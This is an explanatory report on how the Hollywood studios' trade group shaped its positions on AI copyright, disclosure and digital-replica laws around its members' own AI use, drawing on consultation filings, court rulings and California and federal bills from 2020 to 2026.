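# How incumbent industries' own AI plans change their positions on AI regulation

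## Which industries are meant, and what is a change of position?

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade group for the big Hollywood studios, has spent decades asking governments for longer and broader copyright. In 2023 it told the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, that AI did not require new copyright law.

The likely explanation is that the studios plan to use AI themselves, and a company that expects to use a technology bears part of the cost of any rule on it. Whether this explanation holds, and for which industries besides film, depends partly on what counts as an incumbent industry and a change of position.

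An incumbent industry is one whose main business existed before generative AI (AI that produces text, images, video or sound). Examples include film, music, banking and insurance. The term excludes companies founded to build AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

A maximalist position is a standing demand for the strongest available rule on an issue. Copyright owners have long made such demands, and Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, reviewed them in a 2025 lecture that appears in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026). A publisher sued the National Institutes of Health because its librarians photocopied journal articles for researchers, and lost when the Supreme Court split four to four. The film studio Universal argued that every home recording of a television programme infringed copyright, and lost by one vote in 1984. The recording industry then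 opposed digital audio tape, and in 1992 Congress put a levy on the machines and the tapes.

A moderate position is a request to keep existing law, to decide case by case or to narrow a proposed rule, from a group that usually asks for more. A request to keep copyright law as it is therefore counts as moderate from a film studio but not from a software company, which would ordinarily ask for that.

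Companies can also be divided into developers and deployers. A developer builds or trains an AI model, and a deployer uses an AI model, its own or someone else's, in its own business. Lawmakers sometimes define these terms differently. One example is California's AB 412, a bill that would make developers tell copyright owners whether a model learned from their works. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee staff in *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the June 2026 text counted as a developer any business that "substantially modifies" a generative model and uses it commercially in the state. A studio that bought a model and heavily reworked it for its own visual effects could fall under that definition without ever selling AI. The same text had a carve-out (an exemption for a particular group or use) for models that learned only from works the developer owns or has licensed for training.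 A company with a large back catalogue can use that exemption far more easily than a start-up can.

### Four roles in one company

A single company can own material that developers train on, compete with AI products, use AI and build AI at the same time. Thomson Reuters, for example, owns Westlaw, a database of US law whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. It sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used headnotes to train a rival search engine. Thomson Reuters also sells its own AI products. After it won on appeal, its spokesperson said that copyright protects "the intellectual property that fuels fiduciary-grade AI solutions", according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). A company that runs its own AI tools inside a service it sells is both a developer and a deployer.

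The New York Times fills at least three of the roles. It owns articles that OpenAI trained on, it is suing OpenAI, and some of its writers use language models to plan and edit their pieces. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief supporting OpenAI's side of the case, cites the writers' use of the models against the newspaper, as evidence of how much good the models do. The trial judge in the Ross case had treated a similar fact as irrelevant. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025) quotes the judge's opinion that it "does not matter" whether Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tools on the headnotes, because harm to a potential market for training data was enough. An incumbent's own use of AI may or may not weaken its legal claims as an owner, and lawyers for such companies have reason to be careful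 about what they say on either subject.

### What counts as a change

An industry counts as having changed its position only if the public record contains an earlier stance, a plan to use or build AI, and a later stance on the same kind of question.

The earlier stance is the part people most often overlook. Many industries have opposed regulation for as long as records exist. A trade group that fought every disclosure duty for twenty years and now fights an AI disclosure duty has not changed its position, however large its AI budget. The "same kind of question" condition also rules out cases that only look like changes. A studio that wants strong copyright in its films and loose privacy rules for its streaming service is taking positions on two different questions, and has not changed its position on either.

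An investment, a licensing deal, a product or a statement to a regulator about intended use is enough evidence of an AI plan. A chief executive's enthusiasm in an interview is weaker evidence. The plan also has to come before the new position on regulation, or at about the same time.

The best evidence of a stance is usually the consultation record, the published comments that organisations send when a government body asks for views. These comments are signed and dated, and they usually give reasons. Lobbying disclosures, the legally required reports of who lobbied, on what subject and for how much money, are less useful because they show that a company cared about a bill but rarely what position it took. Court filings help where a company has sued or joined a suit. These sources can establish the order of events, but they cannot by themselves establish that the AI plan caused the change.

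Thomson Reuters does not count as having changed its position. It builds AI, but it sued over AI training in 2020 and was still defending the same claim on appeal in September 2026. Its AI plans did not visibly soften its view of copyright, at least where the AI belonged to a competitor.

The same test applies outside copyright. Frontier safety rules give developers of the most capable AI models duties such as testing, reporting and publishing safety plans. Compute controls limit who may buy, export or use advanced AI chips and large amounts of computing power. Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm.

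### AI training and fair use

Generative models are trained by repeated prediction, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee staff. Software first breaks the training material into small units called tokens, which may be syllables, pixels or musical notes. The model then predicts the next token in a sequence. If the prediction is wrong, the software calculates the error and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. This process repeats until the model can reliably imitate the human work it was trained on. The staff cite a report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was trained on about 13 trillion tokens over nearly 100 days. They add that most of the largest commercial language models, if not all, were trained on copyrighted works without the owners' permission.

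US copyright law gives an owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, and a developer has to make copies in order to train. So unless the developer has a licence, it needs a defence. The main one is fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts apply it case by case and weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
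2. the nature of the copied work;
3. how much of the work the copier took;
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

Most of the argument is about the first and fourth factors. Under the first, courts ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it adds something new or serves a different purpose and does not simply replace the original.

Samuelson's lecture summarises both sides' arguments. Copyright owners say that developers copy whole works, often several times and sometimes from pirate sites, that the resulting products compete with the originals, and that owners were willing to sell licences but nobody bought them. Developers say that they analyse works as data and have no interest in the expression in them, that this purpose is very different from an author's, and that licensing on such a scale is impossible. The owners' point about unsold licences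 risks being circular, because if failing to buy a licence counts as market harm, then every unlicensed use harms the market by definition. Samuelson notes that courts have recognised and resisted this circularity.

### Where the courts stand

In June 2026 the California staff knew of only three cases, out of dozens pending, in which a US trial court had ruled directly on the question.

Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, in June 2025. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it switched to buying printed books by the million, cutting them up and scanning the pages. Alsup ruled that training was "quintessentially transformative" and fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic destroyed the originals and so added no new copies. Keeping a library of pirated books was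 not fair use, and Alsup wrote that there was "no carveout" from the Copyright Act for AI companies. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026 and calls the settlement a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That overstates what the settlement shows, since the authors had lost on training and the remaining claim was about piracy. The settlement also meant that no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

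Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another suit by authors, but outlined an argument that future plaintiffs could win with. He agreed that training was highly transformative. But he reasoned that a model that can flood the market with competing books harms authors through "market dilution", even if no single output copies their work, so developers will generally have to pay. The plaintiffs lost largely because they had barely argued this point.

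*Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the only one of these cases with an appeal decision, went the other way. Ross had obtained about 25,000 Westlaw headnotes through a third party and used them to train a search engine that returned passages from judges' opinions, never the headnotes themselves. In 2023 the trial judge thought that a jury should decide whether this was fair use. Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, withdrew that view and rejected the defence outright. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work* (2026). On this view, training was only an intermediate step towards a product that did what Westlaw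 does.

The ruling's reach is disputed. Mills takes it to mean that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, but the quoted passages are much narrower. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test the reasoning almost at once. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied "merger", the doctrine that denies protection where an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. MediaPost's *AI Company Plans To Seek New Hearing In Copyright Fight* (2026) reported in October that Ross planned to ask for a new appeal hearing, so the case may not be over.

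### Where the government stands

The Trump administration sides with the developers. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation, in which it said it believes that training on copyrighted material does not break copyright law. It also acknowledged that others disagree, said the courts should settle the matter, and asked Congress not to interfere (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*).

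On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief in the New York litigation against OpenAI, which appears to be the federal government's first direct intervention in the training cases, according to Lowenstein's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The department argues that collecting works, training on them and producing outputs are different acts, and that courts must judge each separately. It says training shows nothing to the public and so cannot replace the original, while a model's outputs raise their own questions, which must be answered output by output. It rejects Chhabria's dilution theory on the ground that copyright protects an author's particular expression and gives nobody a claim against competition within a genre. By Chhabria's logic, it says, Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences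 worked, would have owed Hemingway something for every later piece she wrote.

This is in tension with the Third Circuit's ruling four weeks later. The Justice Department wants judges to assess training on its own, whereas the appeals judges considered the competing product it was used to build. Ross had pointed the Third Circuit to the brief, and Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters denied that the brief helped Ross. The brief and the ruling are perhaps reconcilable, since a legal search engine is a much closer substitute for a competing legal database than a general chatbot is for a newspaper. But the New York trial court hearing the OpenAI case does not have to follow either the Third Circuit or the Justice Department.

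The lawyers also argue in the brief that a licensing requirement would leave only the largest technology companies able to afford training, and that the fees would work as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". They take no position on whether licensing at that scale is feasible. They write almost entirely about text, so it is unclear whether the argument would hold for film, images or music.

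This was also not the settled view of the whole government. In May 2025, a Copyright Office report appeared to endorse a theory much like Chhabria's. The Justice Department now says that report deserves no deference. The brief surprised key agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026) in *Scoop*.

When the Justice Department filed, the OpenAI case was heading for summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide without a trial (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *United States files statement of interest in OpenAI lawsuits*, 2026). In late November 2026 Giella still described the training question as unsettled. It was even less settled when the studios filed in 2023, because all three trial rulings on fair use came in 2025. An owner who asked the government in 2023 to leave copyright law alone could do so hoping to win under it, since no court had yet decided how it applied to training.

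## Why did the film studios say that AI needed no new copyright law?

According to Techdirt's *When Even Hollywood Doesn't Want To Expand Copyright Laws*, a commentary from autumn 2023, the Motion Picture Association had hardly ever passed up a chance to ask for more copyright until the Copyright Office asked about AI. Techdirt is not neutral, since its writers oppose broader copyright and had told the Office to leave the law alone. But the account fits what the studios have done in court, including Universal's attempt to stop home taping.

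On AI in particular, though, the MPA took the mild line well before 2023.

### The 2020 comments

In January 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Motion Picture Association (2020) answered questions from the US Patent and Trademark Office about who owns a work made with AI, who is liable when an AI system infringes copyright, and whether fair use allows copying large numbers of works for training. On all three, it urged "restraint" and thought courts could manage with existing law.

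The MPA drew on two precedents. In 1965, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, advised Congress to deal with computers through general rules that would survive unforeseen changes. The Register was mainly worried about copyright owners, because rules written around the technology of the day could leave authors' rights worth much less as technology advanced. In the late 1970s, a national commission recommended leaving new technologies to the federal courts, case by case. Given the Register's reasoning, the MPA's argument against new law was also an argument for strong copyright.

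The MPA's argument on fair use worked the same way. It pointed out that the fourth factor, the effect on the market, also covers markets that don't exist yet but are likely to develop. The market for AI training licences could be one of these. The trial judge in Thomson Reuters v. Ross later accepted much the same argument.

The studios were also already using AI in 2020. The MPA mentioned photorealistic effects, help for animators, protection for actors and stunt doubles, and faster filming and editing. It wanted clear ownership rules because studios buy or license screenplays, music, photographs and effects from others. The programmer, the data supplier and the system's operator might all claim a share in one AI-made work, and a studio that had properly licensed an AI-made effect did not want another claimant to sue it for infringement.

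The MPA's position on AI therefore did not change between 2020 and 2023, so neither the boom in generative AI nor the Hollywood strikes of 2023 can have produced it. The MPA's demands on AI differ from its usual demands on copyright, and it reported its members' use of AI in the same 2020 comments.

### The reason the MPA gave in 2023

The U.S. Copyright Office opened its inquiry in August 2023 with a notice, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023). The Motion Picture Association (MPA) filed its comments on 30 October. In its own summary, *MPA Comments to the U.S. Copyright Office* (2023), the MPA concluded that, at least for the time being, there was "no need for legislation or special rules" to apply copyright to AI.

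The summary also describes the interests behind that conclusion. Strong copyright is the backbone of the industry, but the studios also have a "strong interest in developing creator-driven tools", including AI. The Motion Picture Association (MPA) called this a "uniquely balanced perspective". In its December reply to other organisations' comments, it described its members both as owners of popular works and as innovators and consumers who use AI.

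The reply lists what studios use AI for:

- rotoscoping, in which artists alter individual frames so that live action lines up with computer-generated images;
- making actors look older or younger;
- correcting colour, sharpening detail and removing blur;
- removing unwanted objects and improving backgrounds;
- stunts.

The MPA admitted that few people would think of these as generative AI. But the Copyright Office had defined generative AI as technology with "outputs in the form of expressive material", which was so broad that a rule meant for chatbots and image generators could also apply to a visual-effects department.

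The two 2023 filings contain eight main requests on copyright and disclosure. How strict each request is depends on who would have to comply.

| Request | For AI developers | For studios that use AI |
|---|---|---|
| No new AI legislation in copyright | Mixed: no exemption for training, but no new duty either | Mild |
| No text and data mining exception | Strict | Strict only if a studio trains on other people's works |
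| Fair use decided case by case | Fairly strict: the developer must prove its defence | The same rule |
| Records of training material | Strict for public systems trained on unlicensed works | No duty for tools trained on owned or licensed works |
| Labels on AI output | Possible for public AI services | No labels on films |
| No copyright in style | Mild | Mild |
| Easier registration of AI-assisted works | Mild, since it makes their tools more useful | Mild on AI use, and it gives studios more copyright |
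| Developers can be liable for infringement | Strict | Little effect unless the studio is a developer |

### Training, fair use and liability

In the reply, the MPA's request for no new legislation is mostly an argument against giving AI developers an exemption, though it sounds like a concession to them. The request also meant turning down new rights for copyright owners. Universal Music Group had proposed an amendment that would make AI training one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights. The MPA mentioned this proposal in a footnote and did not endorse it. A group in the habit of asking for the strongest rule could easily have endorsed it.

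A text and data mining exception is a statutory permission to copy works for computer analysis, which can cover AI training. Anthropic had asked for consistency with the exceptions in Japan and Singapore, and the Wikimedia Foundation had recommended the European Union's version. The MPA replied that only a small minority of countries had such exceptions, and that the UK was reconsidering the scope of its own. Under US law, the person who copies a work has to show that the copying was fair, and the MPA's main legal objection was that an exception would remove this burden. It also objected that creators would subsidise commercial AI companies through unpaid use of their works.

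The MPA rejected both the view that training is always fair use and the view that it never is. It devoted about ten pages of the reply to the developers' claims, but only one paragraph to the claim that training is essentially never fair.

The MPA asked the Copyright Office to correct four statements, including the claim that training does not involve copying in the legal sense. OpenAI had compared its models to a person who reads a book and puts it down. The MPA answered that the question under the Copyright Act is whether someone made a copy, and pointed out that Google and Anthropic had both acknowledged that training makes copies.

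The MPA also disputed the claim that training is always fair use. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that investors put billions of dollars into AI on the understanding that copying to extract statistical facts was legal. The MPA replied that copyright owners had invested billions too, and that developers who wanted certainty could buy licences.

The MPA also denied that courts recognise any doctrine of "non-expressive use". Pamela Samuelson and two other copyright scholars had argued that copying for training is only the first step of an analysis that usually produces abstract data and does not communicate the author's expression to the public. The MPA said that the cases they relied on, such as the one about Google's book scanning, were decided on the four fair use factors and the particular markets involved.

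It also distinguished *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 case in which a court allowed the copying of game code because copying was the only way to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. But anyone can see the unprotected parts of a film by watching it. This is a good point about *Sega*, but it does not settle whether training is transformative, and two of the three trial judges who had ruled by mid-2026 held that it was.

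The remaining statement was that only the users of an AI system can be liable for what it produces. TechNet, a technology industry group, had compared an AI developer to the maker of a word processor. The MPA argued that developers can be directly liable for the copies they make in training, if fair use does not apply, and secondarily liable when users infringe. It had to explain why this was consistent with Universal's 1984 loss to Sony over the video recorder, which protected the maker of a machine that people could use to infringe. It said that Sony sold a product and had no further relationship with the buyer, while an AI developer runs a service and decides what it can produce, including which guardrails to add.

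In 2020 the MPA had already written that designers, owners and operators of AI systems could be liable under existing law. By December 2023 its argument was about developers. The earlier word "operators" could describe a studio that runs its own AI tools, but the wording may have changed only because of the comments the MPA was answering.

### Records, labels, style and registration

Several groups wanted AI companies to disclose what they had trained on. The Authors Guild, for example, asked for a complete public list of copyrighted works, with the web address of each source. The MPA did not oppose disclosure, saying it understood why owners need to know when someone has copied their works in bulk. But it wanted the duty to apply only to companies that offer AI systems to the public and trained them on unlicensed material. A studio that used a tool built from its own films would have nothing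 to disclose. The MPA argued that disclosure in such cases would bring no benefit and could be a significant burden. California's AB 412 has a similar exemption for owned and licensed works.

This is probably the clearest case of the studios' own AI use shaping a request. They wanted a rule for other companies but said they should be exempt because of how they use AI.

They made a similar distinction on labels, saying that public AI services might reasonably have to label their output but that people who use AI to make fiction and other expressive works should not have to. The MPA argued that a mandatory label is compelled speech, which the First Amendment allows only if the rule is narrow and serves a compelling interest such as preventing deception.

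One precedent the MPA cited was a 2016 case in which a federal court held that it had a constitutional right not to apply the ratings a plaintiff wanted to films that showed smoking. So the studios were resisting compulsory notices on films before generative AI existed. By the test used here, their opposition to AI labels is not a change of position, even though it protects their AI plans.

The Authors Guild asked Congress for a right to control and be paid for AI output that copies a recognisable style. The MPA, which represents the studios, opposed this. It argued that copyright protects expression, not ideas, and that style is too vague to own, so creators could be sued for imitation that nobody could define. This position looks moderate for a group that favours broad copyright, but film studios have good reasons apart from AI to oppose a right in style, since their own films imitate earlier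 ones.

The studios did ask for more flexibility on copyright registration. US copyright protects only human authorship, and in March 2023 the Copyright Office told applicants to disclaim any AI-generated material that was more than trivial. The MPA thought this guidance and two decisions on pictures made with the image generator Midjourney were too rigid.

The MPA asked the Copyright Office to return to *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the 1884 case in which the Supreme Court held that a photograph could have an author. Under *Sarony*, authorship depends on whether a work represents the author's "original intellectual conceptions". The Court looked at choices such as how the photographer selected and arranged the picture's contents. The MPA said that *Sarony* does not require a person to be able to predict or control the exact output, whereas the Office had given weight to both. On the MPA's reading,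 a director who chose among AI-generated backgrounds and altered the result would have a much better claim to be their author.

The MPA also asked that studios not have to disclaim copyrightable parts of a film just because people used AI as a tool to make them. It wanted applicants to disclaim purely AI-generated material only if it formed "an appreciable portion of the work as a whole". A film combines many elements from many tools, so a low threshold would force a studio to make difficult judgements about each element. The Office had said that ordinary use of Photoshop needed no disclaimer, but had not said which other tools counted as similar.

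In its reply, the MPA opposed Stability AI, an image-generator company, on training but cited it for support on authorship. It did the same with Samuelson and the other two scholars, quoting their view that a prompt could in some cases be detailed enough to make its writer an author. The studios disagreed with developers about training but largely agreed with them about who owns a model's output.

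The Copyright Office did not give the studios what they wanted. Its report concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to be authors, at least with current technology, according to a summary for the entertainment industry by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). *My Own Three Hands* (Gates, Backman et al., 2025) notes that applicants still had to disclaim AI-generated portions in 2025.

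This matters commercially because anyone may copy the parts of a film that copyright does not cover. VIP+ (2025), the research arm of the trade paper Variety, reported that the major studios still distrusted generative video and image models for on-screen material, partly because they doubted they could copyright the output. Of the eight requests, registration probably had the most direct effect on what the studios could do with AI.

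### Techdirt's reading of the motive

According to Techdirt, the studios feared that if Congress reopened the Copyright Act, new rules might limit how people can use AI, and the studios wanted to use it themselves. Techdirt connected this to the writers' strike, which had just ended, and the ongoing actors' strike, since AI was central to both. It contrasted the studios with Barry Diller, whose internet company IAC owns the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith. Diller wanted a new law establishing that fair use does not cover AI. Techdirt concluded that big companies ask for whatever suits their own finances.

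Techdirt's explanation is one commentator's inference, offered with an "I think". The strikes cannot fully explain the studios' position, because the Motion Picture Association (MPA) already held it in 2020. But the MPA's own words partly support the motive Techdirt suggested. In a statement for a Senate forum on AI on 29 November 2023, the MPA urged lawmakers "not to impede either current or potential future uses" of the studios' tools (Motion Picture Association, 2023).

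But the MPA explicitly tied its position to its members' AI plans only for rules on records, labels and registration. It wanted no new law on training because, it said, the courts were competent and existing law already covered the question. A studio with no interest in using AI could have made the same argument if it expected to win in court.

### What changed after 2023

The Senate statement, like the 2023 filings, favored no change to the Copyright Act, narrow record-keeping and no labels on entertainment. As an example, it described a superhero flying between skyscrapers, a scene the MPA saw no reason to label "MADE WITH AI". It also predicted that courts would start ruling on AI training in 2024, but they started in 2025.

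The next major submission was about digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made copies of a person's voice or likeness. MPA lawyers and executives from six studios met the Copyright Office in May 2024, and the MPA's lawyer Sheffner (2024), in *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting on May 13, 2024*, set out their position. Here they accepted a new federal law, because an unauthorised replica could replace an actor's performance and cost the actor work. But they wanted six exemptions:

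1. documentaries, docudramas, biographical works and any other portrayal of a person as himself or herself;
2. news, sport and material of political or educational value;
3. comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody;
4. incidental or fleeting uses;
5. uses that a union agreement already covers;
6. advertisements for works that contain any of these uses.

The first two would not protect a replica that was intended to pass for an authentic recording and succeeded in doing so. The MPA also wanted the law to cover only highly realistic copies, which would leave out cartoon versions of real people. It asked that the federal law preempt state laws on replicas in films and other expressive works, but not those on replicas in advertising or merchandise.

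Sheffner's reasons are hard to reconcile with what the MPA said about training. He wrote that film-makers need "clarity and certainty" before they spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that Congress is not allowed to pass a broad law on replicas and leave courts to decide case by case which uses are lawful. Developers had asked for certainty about training on similar grounds, and the MPA had told them that case-by-case judgement was the right method.

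Legal differences justify treating fair use and digital replica rights somewhat differently. Fair use has a long body of case law and itself protects free speech, whereas digital replica rights are new and few courts have interpreted them. But the MPA also wanted exemptions in advance from replica rights, where its members would be the users, and case-by-case decisions on fair use, where they would be the owners.

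In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for an AI action plan. In its March reply, the Motion Picture Association (2025) again saw no need for new US copyright legislation and repeated its requests on records, labels and authorship. Most of the new material was about other countries and licensing. The association called the copyright exceptions in Japan and Singapore "overbroad" and asked the administration to oppose such exceptions at home and abroad. It argued that they probably break the "three-step test" in international copyright treaties, which requires that an exception cover only certain special cases, not conflict with normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably harm the owner.

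The MPA also said that its members would "vigorously oppose" compulsory licensing of their works. Under a compulsory licence, anyone may use a work on terms set by law, whether or not the owner agrees. This would be a compromise between free training and a separate negotiation with every owner, but the studios preferred to negotiate.

By then Amazon Studios had joined the MPA, so one member belonged to a company that builds and sells AI models. This did not soften the association's position on training.

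The Motion Picture Association (MPA) used trade policy for the same purpose. Each year the US Trade Representative collects complaints for a report on foreign trade barriers, and the MPA filed comments for the 2025 edition in October 2024. Complete Music Update's *Hollywood studios say AI training opt-out critical, Singapore must clarify copyright rules*, apparently describing that filing, reports that the studios wanted the US government to press countries that have or want exceptions for AI training, and insisted that owners must always be able to opt out. AI is only one item on the MPA's trade agenda. Its 2026 testimony to a House trade subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Anissa Brennan* (Brennan, 2026), concentrated on foreign levies and quotas for streaming services.

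A year after the trade filing, the Motion Picture Association (2025) put more emphasis on getting permission first. In September 2025 the White House asked which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI. The association replied in October that wherever fair use does not excuse training, the developer needs "affirmative, opt-in consent (i.e., a license)". It described opt-outs as complex, said there was still significant debate about how an owner could effectively express one, and called the claim that licensing would stifle AI "patently false". This position is compatible with the trade filing, because an opt-out may be the least bad arrangement in a country that already has a copyright exception.

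The MPA still asked for no change to US law after two federal judges ruled for AI developers on training in June 2025. If it had wanted a statute only as insurance against losing in court, those rulings would have given it a reason to ask for one.

The MPA's October 2025 comments also described more uses of AI, adding early brainstorming, pre-visualisation (mocking up scenes before filming) and the restoration of older works. They left out the ageing and de-ageing of actors, which the MPA had mentioned in March.

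### What "moderate" means for the studios

The studios did not ask for a new US statute on training, declined to support new rights over training or style, and accepted that some unlicensed training might be fair use. They also did not want disclosure rules to apply to their own productions.

The studios never accepted that developers may train on films without paying. In every filing since 2020 the MPA has left open the possibility that unlicensed training infringes copyright, and from 2023 it argued at length that developers could be liable. It did not need a new law to make that claim. In February 2026 the MPA sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over the video generator Seedance 2.0, according to a Los Angeles Times story quoted by Currier (2026).

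The following month, the MPA showed how much weight it puts on the courts by welcoming the White House's framework for AI legislation, although the framework sides with developers on training. In the *MPA Statement on White House’s National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Motion Picture Association's chief executive, Charles Rivkin, praised the administration for acknowledging the disagreement and leaving it to judges.

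Two days earlier the UK government had dropped its preference for a new exception covering commercial AI training, and the Motion Picture Association also welcomed that change in its *MPA Statement on UK Government Report and Impact Assessment* (2026). In both countries the studios supported existing law, under which a developer without a licence still risks losing in court.

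## Which AI bills have the studios fought, backed or left alone since?

The studios left copyright to the courts but still lobbied on AI bills. Since 2024, California lawmakers have written a series of AI bills that affect film-making, most of them about who may copy a performer and when an advertiser must disclose that a performer is not real. The MPA opposed or tried to amend several of them. It took no recorded position on California's AB 412, which would have let copyright owners find out whether developers had trained on their works.

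### Actors' contracts and dead celebrities

The actors' strike ended in late 2023 with a union contract that set terms for digital replicas. The next year Assembly Member Ash Kalra proposed AB 2602, which would give performers without a union contract some of the same protection. It targeted clauses that let a company use a performer's real or "simulated" voice and likeness "throughout the universe and in perpetuity". The April 2024 text would have made a clause about new digital-replica performances unenforceable if it did not define every proposed use and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation.

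The MPA opposed the bill unless Kalra changed it, arguing that it would "legislate a subject of collective bargaining" and override the contract the actors had just won. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024), an analysis by the committee's staff, the amendments granted most of what the MPA asked for:

- A clause now needed only a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses", wording that comes from the union contract.
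- The replica terms could sit inside an ordinary employment contract if the performer signed or initialled them, where the earlier text required a standalone agreement.
- A digital replica had to be so close to the real person that a layperson could not readily tell the difference. The earlier text covered any computer-generated likeness that was "readily identifiable".

The new definition probably matters most to film-makers. Viewers can easily recognize an actor in an animated caricature, but they wouldn't mistake it for the actor. The MPA asked the Copyright Office for a similar limit a few weeks later. The amended bill added few duties for studios that already followed the union contract, and most of the burden fell on producers who hire non-union performers.

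Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1836, from the same year, lets the heirs of dead celebrities sue over unauthorised digital replicas in films and sound recordings. CalMatters' *Motion Picture Association Of America*, a page in its database of legislative testimony, lists MPA lobbyists at hearings on the bill in May and July 2024. The law as enacted exempts news, satire, incidental uses, and documentary and biographical portrayals, including partly fictional ones. These are close to the exemptions that the MPA requested from the Copyright Office that May. But the drafters of a federal bill had been using a similar list since 2023, so the exemptions cannot be attributed to the MPA alone. California enacted both bills in 2024.

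### The NO FAKES Act

The federal bill was the NO FAKES Act, which would give every person a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Four senators published a draft in October 2023. At a Senate hearing on 30 April 2024, the MPA's lawyer Ben Sheffner warned that a law of this kind regulates the content of speech, and that the First Amendment sharply limits such laws. He wanted Congress to draft the law narrowly, but did not reject the idea of a federal law.

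The senators introduced a revised bill on 31 July 2024, and the MPA endorsed it, along with Disney, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI and IBM.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, was probably the most valuable of the changes for the studios. The 2023 draft left state laws in place, but the introduced bill would override state claims about digital replicas in expressive works such as films, with exceptions that include older state laws. In May, Sheffner had asked the Copyright Office for this kind of preemption. The bill also covered only "highly realistic" replicas and deferred to union agreements on the terms of a performer's licence. The exemptions for biography, news and satire had been in the draft from the start, so they cannot explain why the MPA came to support the bill.

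The MPA's view of replica laws changed less than its view of the bill. It set out its conditions in May, and the July text met most of them. A studio that wants to use replicas in its own films could reasonably prefer one federal law with known exemptions to a different one in every state. It also has a reason unrelated to its AI plans, because film-makers were portraying real people without permission long before AI and had always resisted laws that might stop them.

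The sponsors reintroduced the bill in April 2025, again with the MPA's support. In March 2026 the White House was still recommending that Congress consider a law on the subject.

### Injunctions and accidental voices

SB 683, a 2025 California bill, made it easier for people to get a quick court order against the unauthorised use of their name, voice or likeness. CalMatters gives the MPA's last recorded position as "Against" and lists its lobbyist at a June 2025 hearing. The bill became law. Such an order can worry a studio more than damages because it can delay a film the studio has already paid for, whether or not the film was made with AI.

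SB 11, by Senator Angelique Ashby, raised a problem that only users of AI would have. Under the spring 2025 text, a digital replica would count as a real person's voice or likeness if a reasonable person would believe it was genuine. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 11 (Ashby) Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), a letter to a Senate committee, argued that this could punish a studio for a coincidence. If a studio paid to use one actor's voice and altered it with AI, and the result happened to sound like a second actor unknown to the studio, the second actor could claim a share of the profits. The second actor would have no claim if the studio had instead hired a human who sounded like them.

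Business, advertising and technology groups signed the letter, but the MPA did not. The signatories included TechNet, which had opposed the MPA over who is liable for AI output. The groups argued for the studios' position because their own members also want to use synthetic voices.

### Synthetic performers in advertisements

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated figure that looks or sounds human but does not correspond to any real person. The best-known is Tilly Norwood, an "actress" created in 2025. Ashby's SB 1050, which SAG-AFTRA sponsored in 2026, requires advertisements to disclose when a performer is synthetic.

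The bill never targeted films, and from the February 2026 text onwards it exempted advertisements for films, television programmes, video games and other expressive works if the advertisement used the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself. A film trailer that showed an AI-generated character as the film did would need no label.

The MPA still opposed the bill, because its members also own streaming services and broadcast networks that carry other companies' advertisements. The February text applied to anyone who used a synthetic performer "in connection with the creation or dissemination" of an advertisement, and the MPA read this as making the carrier liable. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), it wrote that a streaming service "cannot possibly police advertising content"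 in this way. It pointed out that California's false advertising law already exempts broadcasters and publishers, and it asked for a text closer to New York's. The New York law, enacted in 2025, applies only to people who produce or create an advertisement and actually know that it contains a synthetic performer, and it exempts the medium that carries the advertisement.

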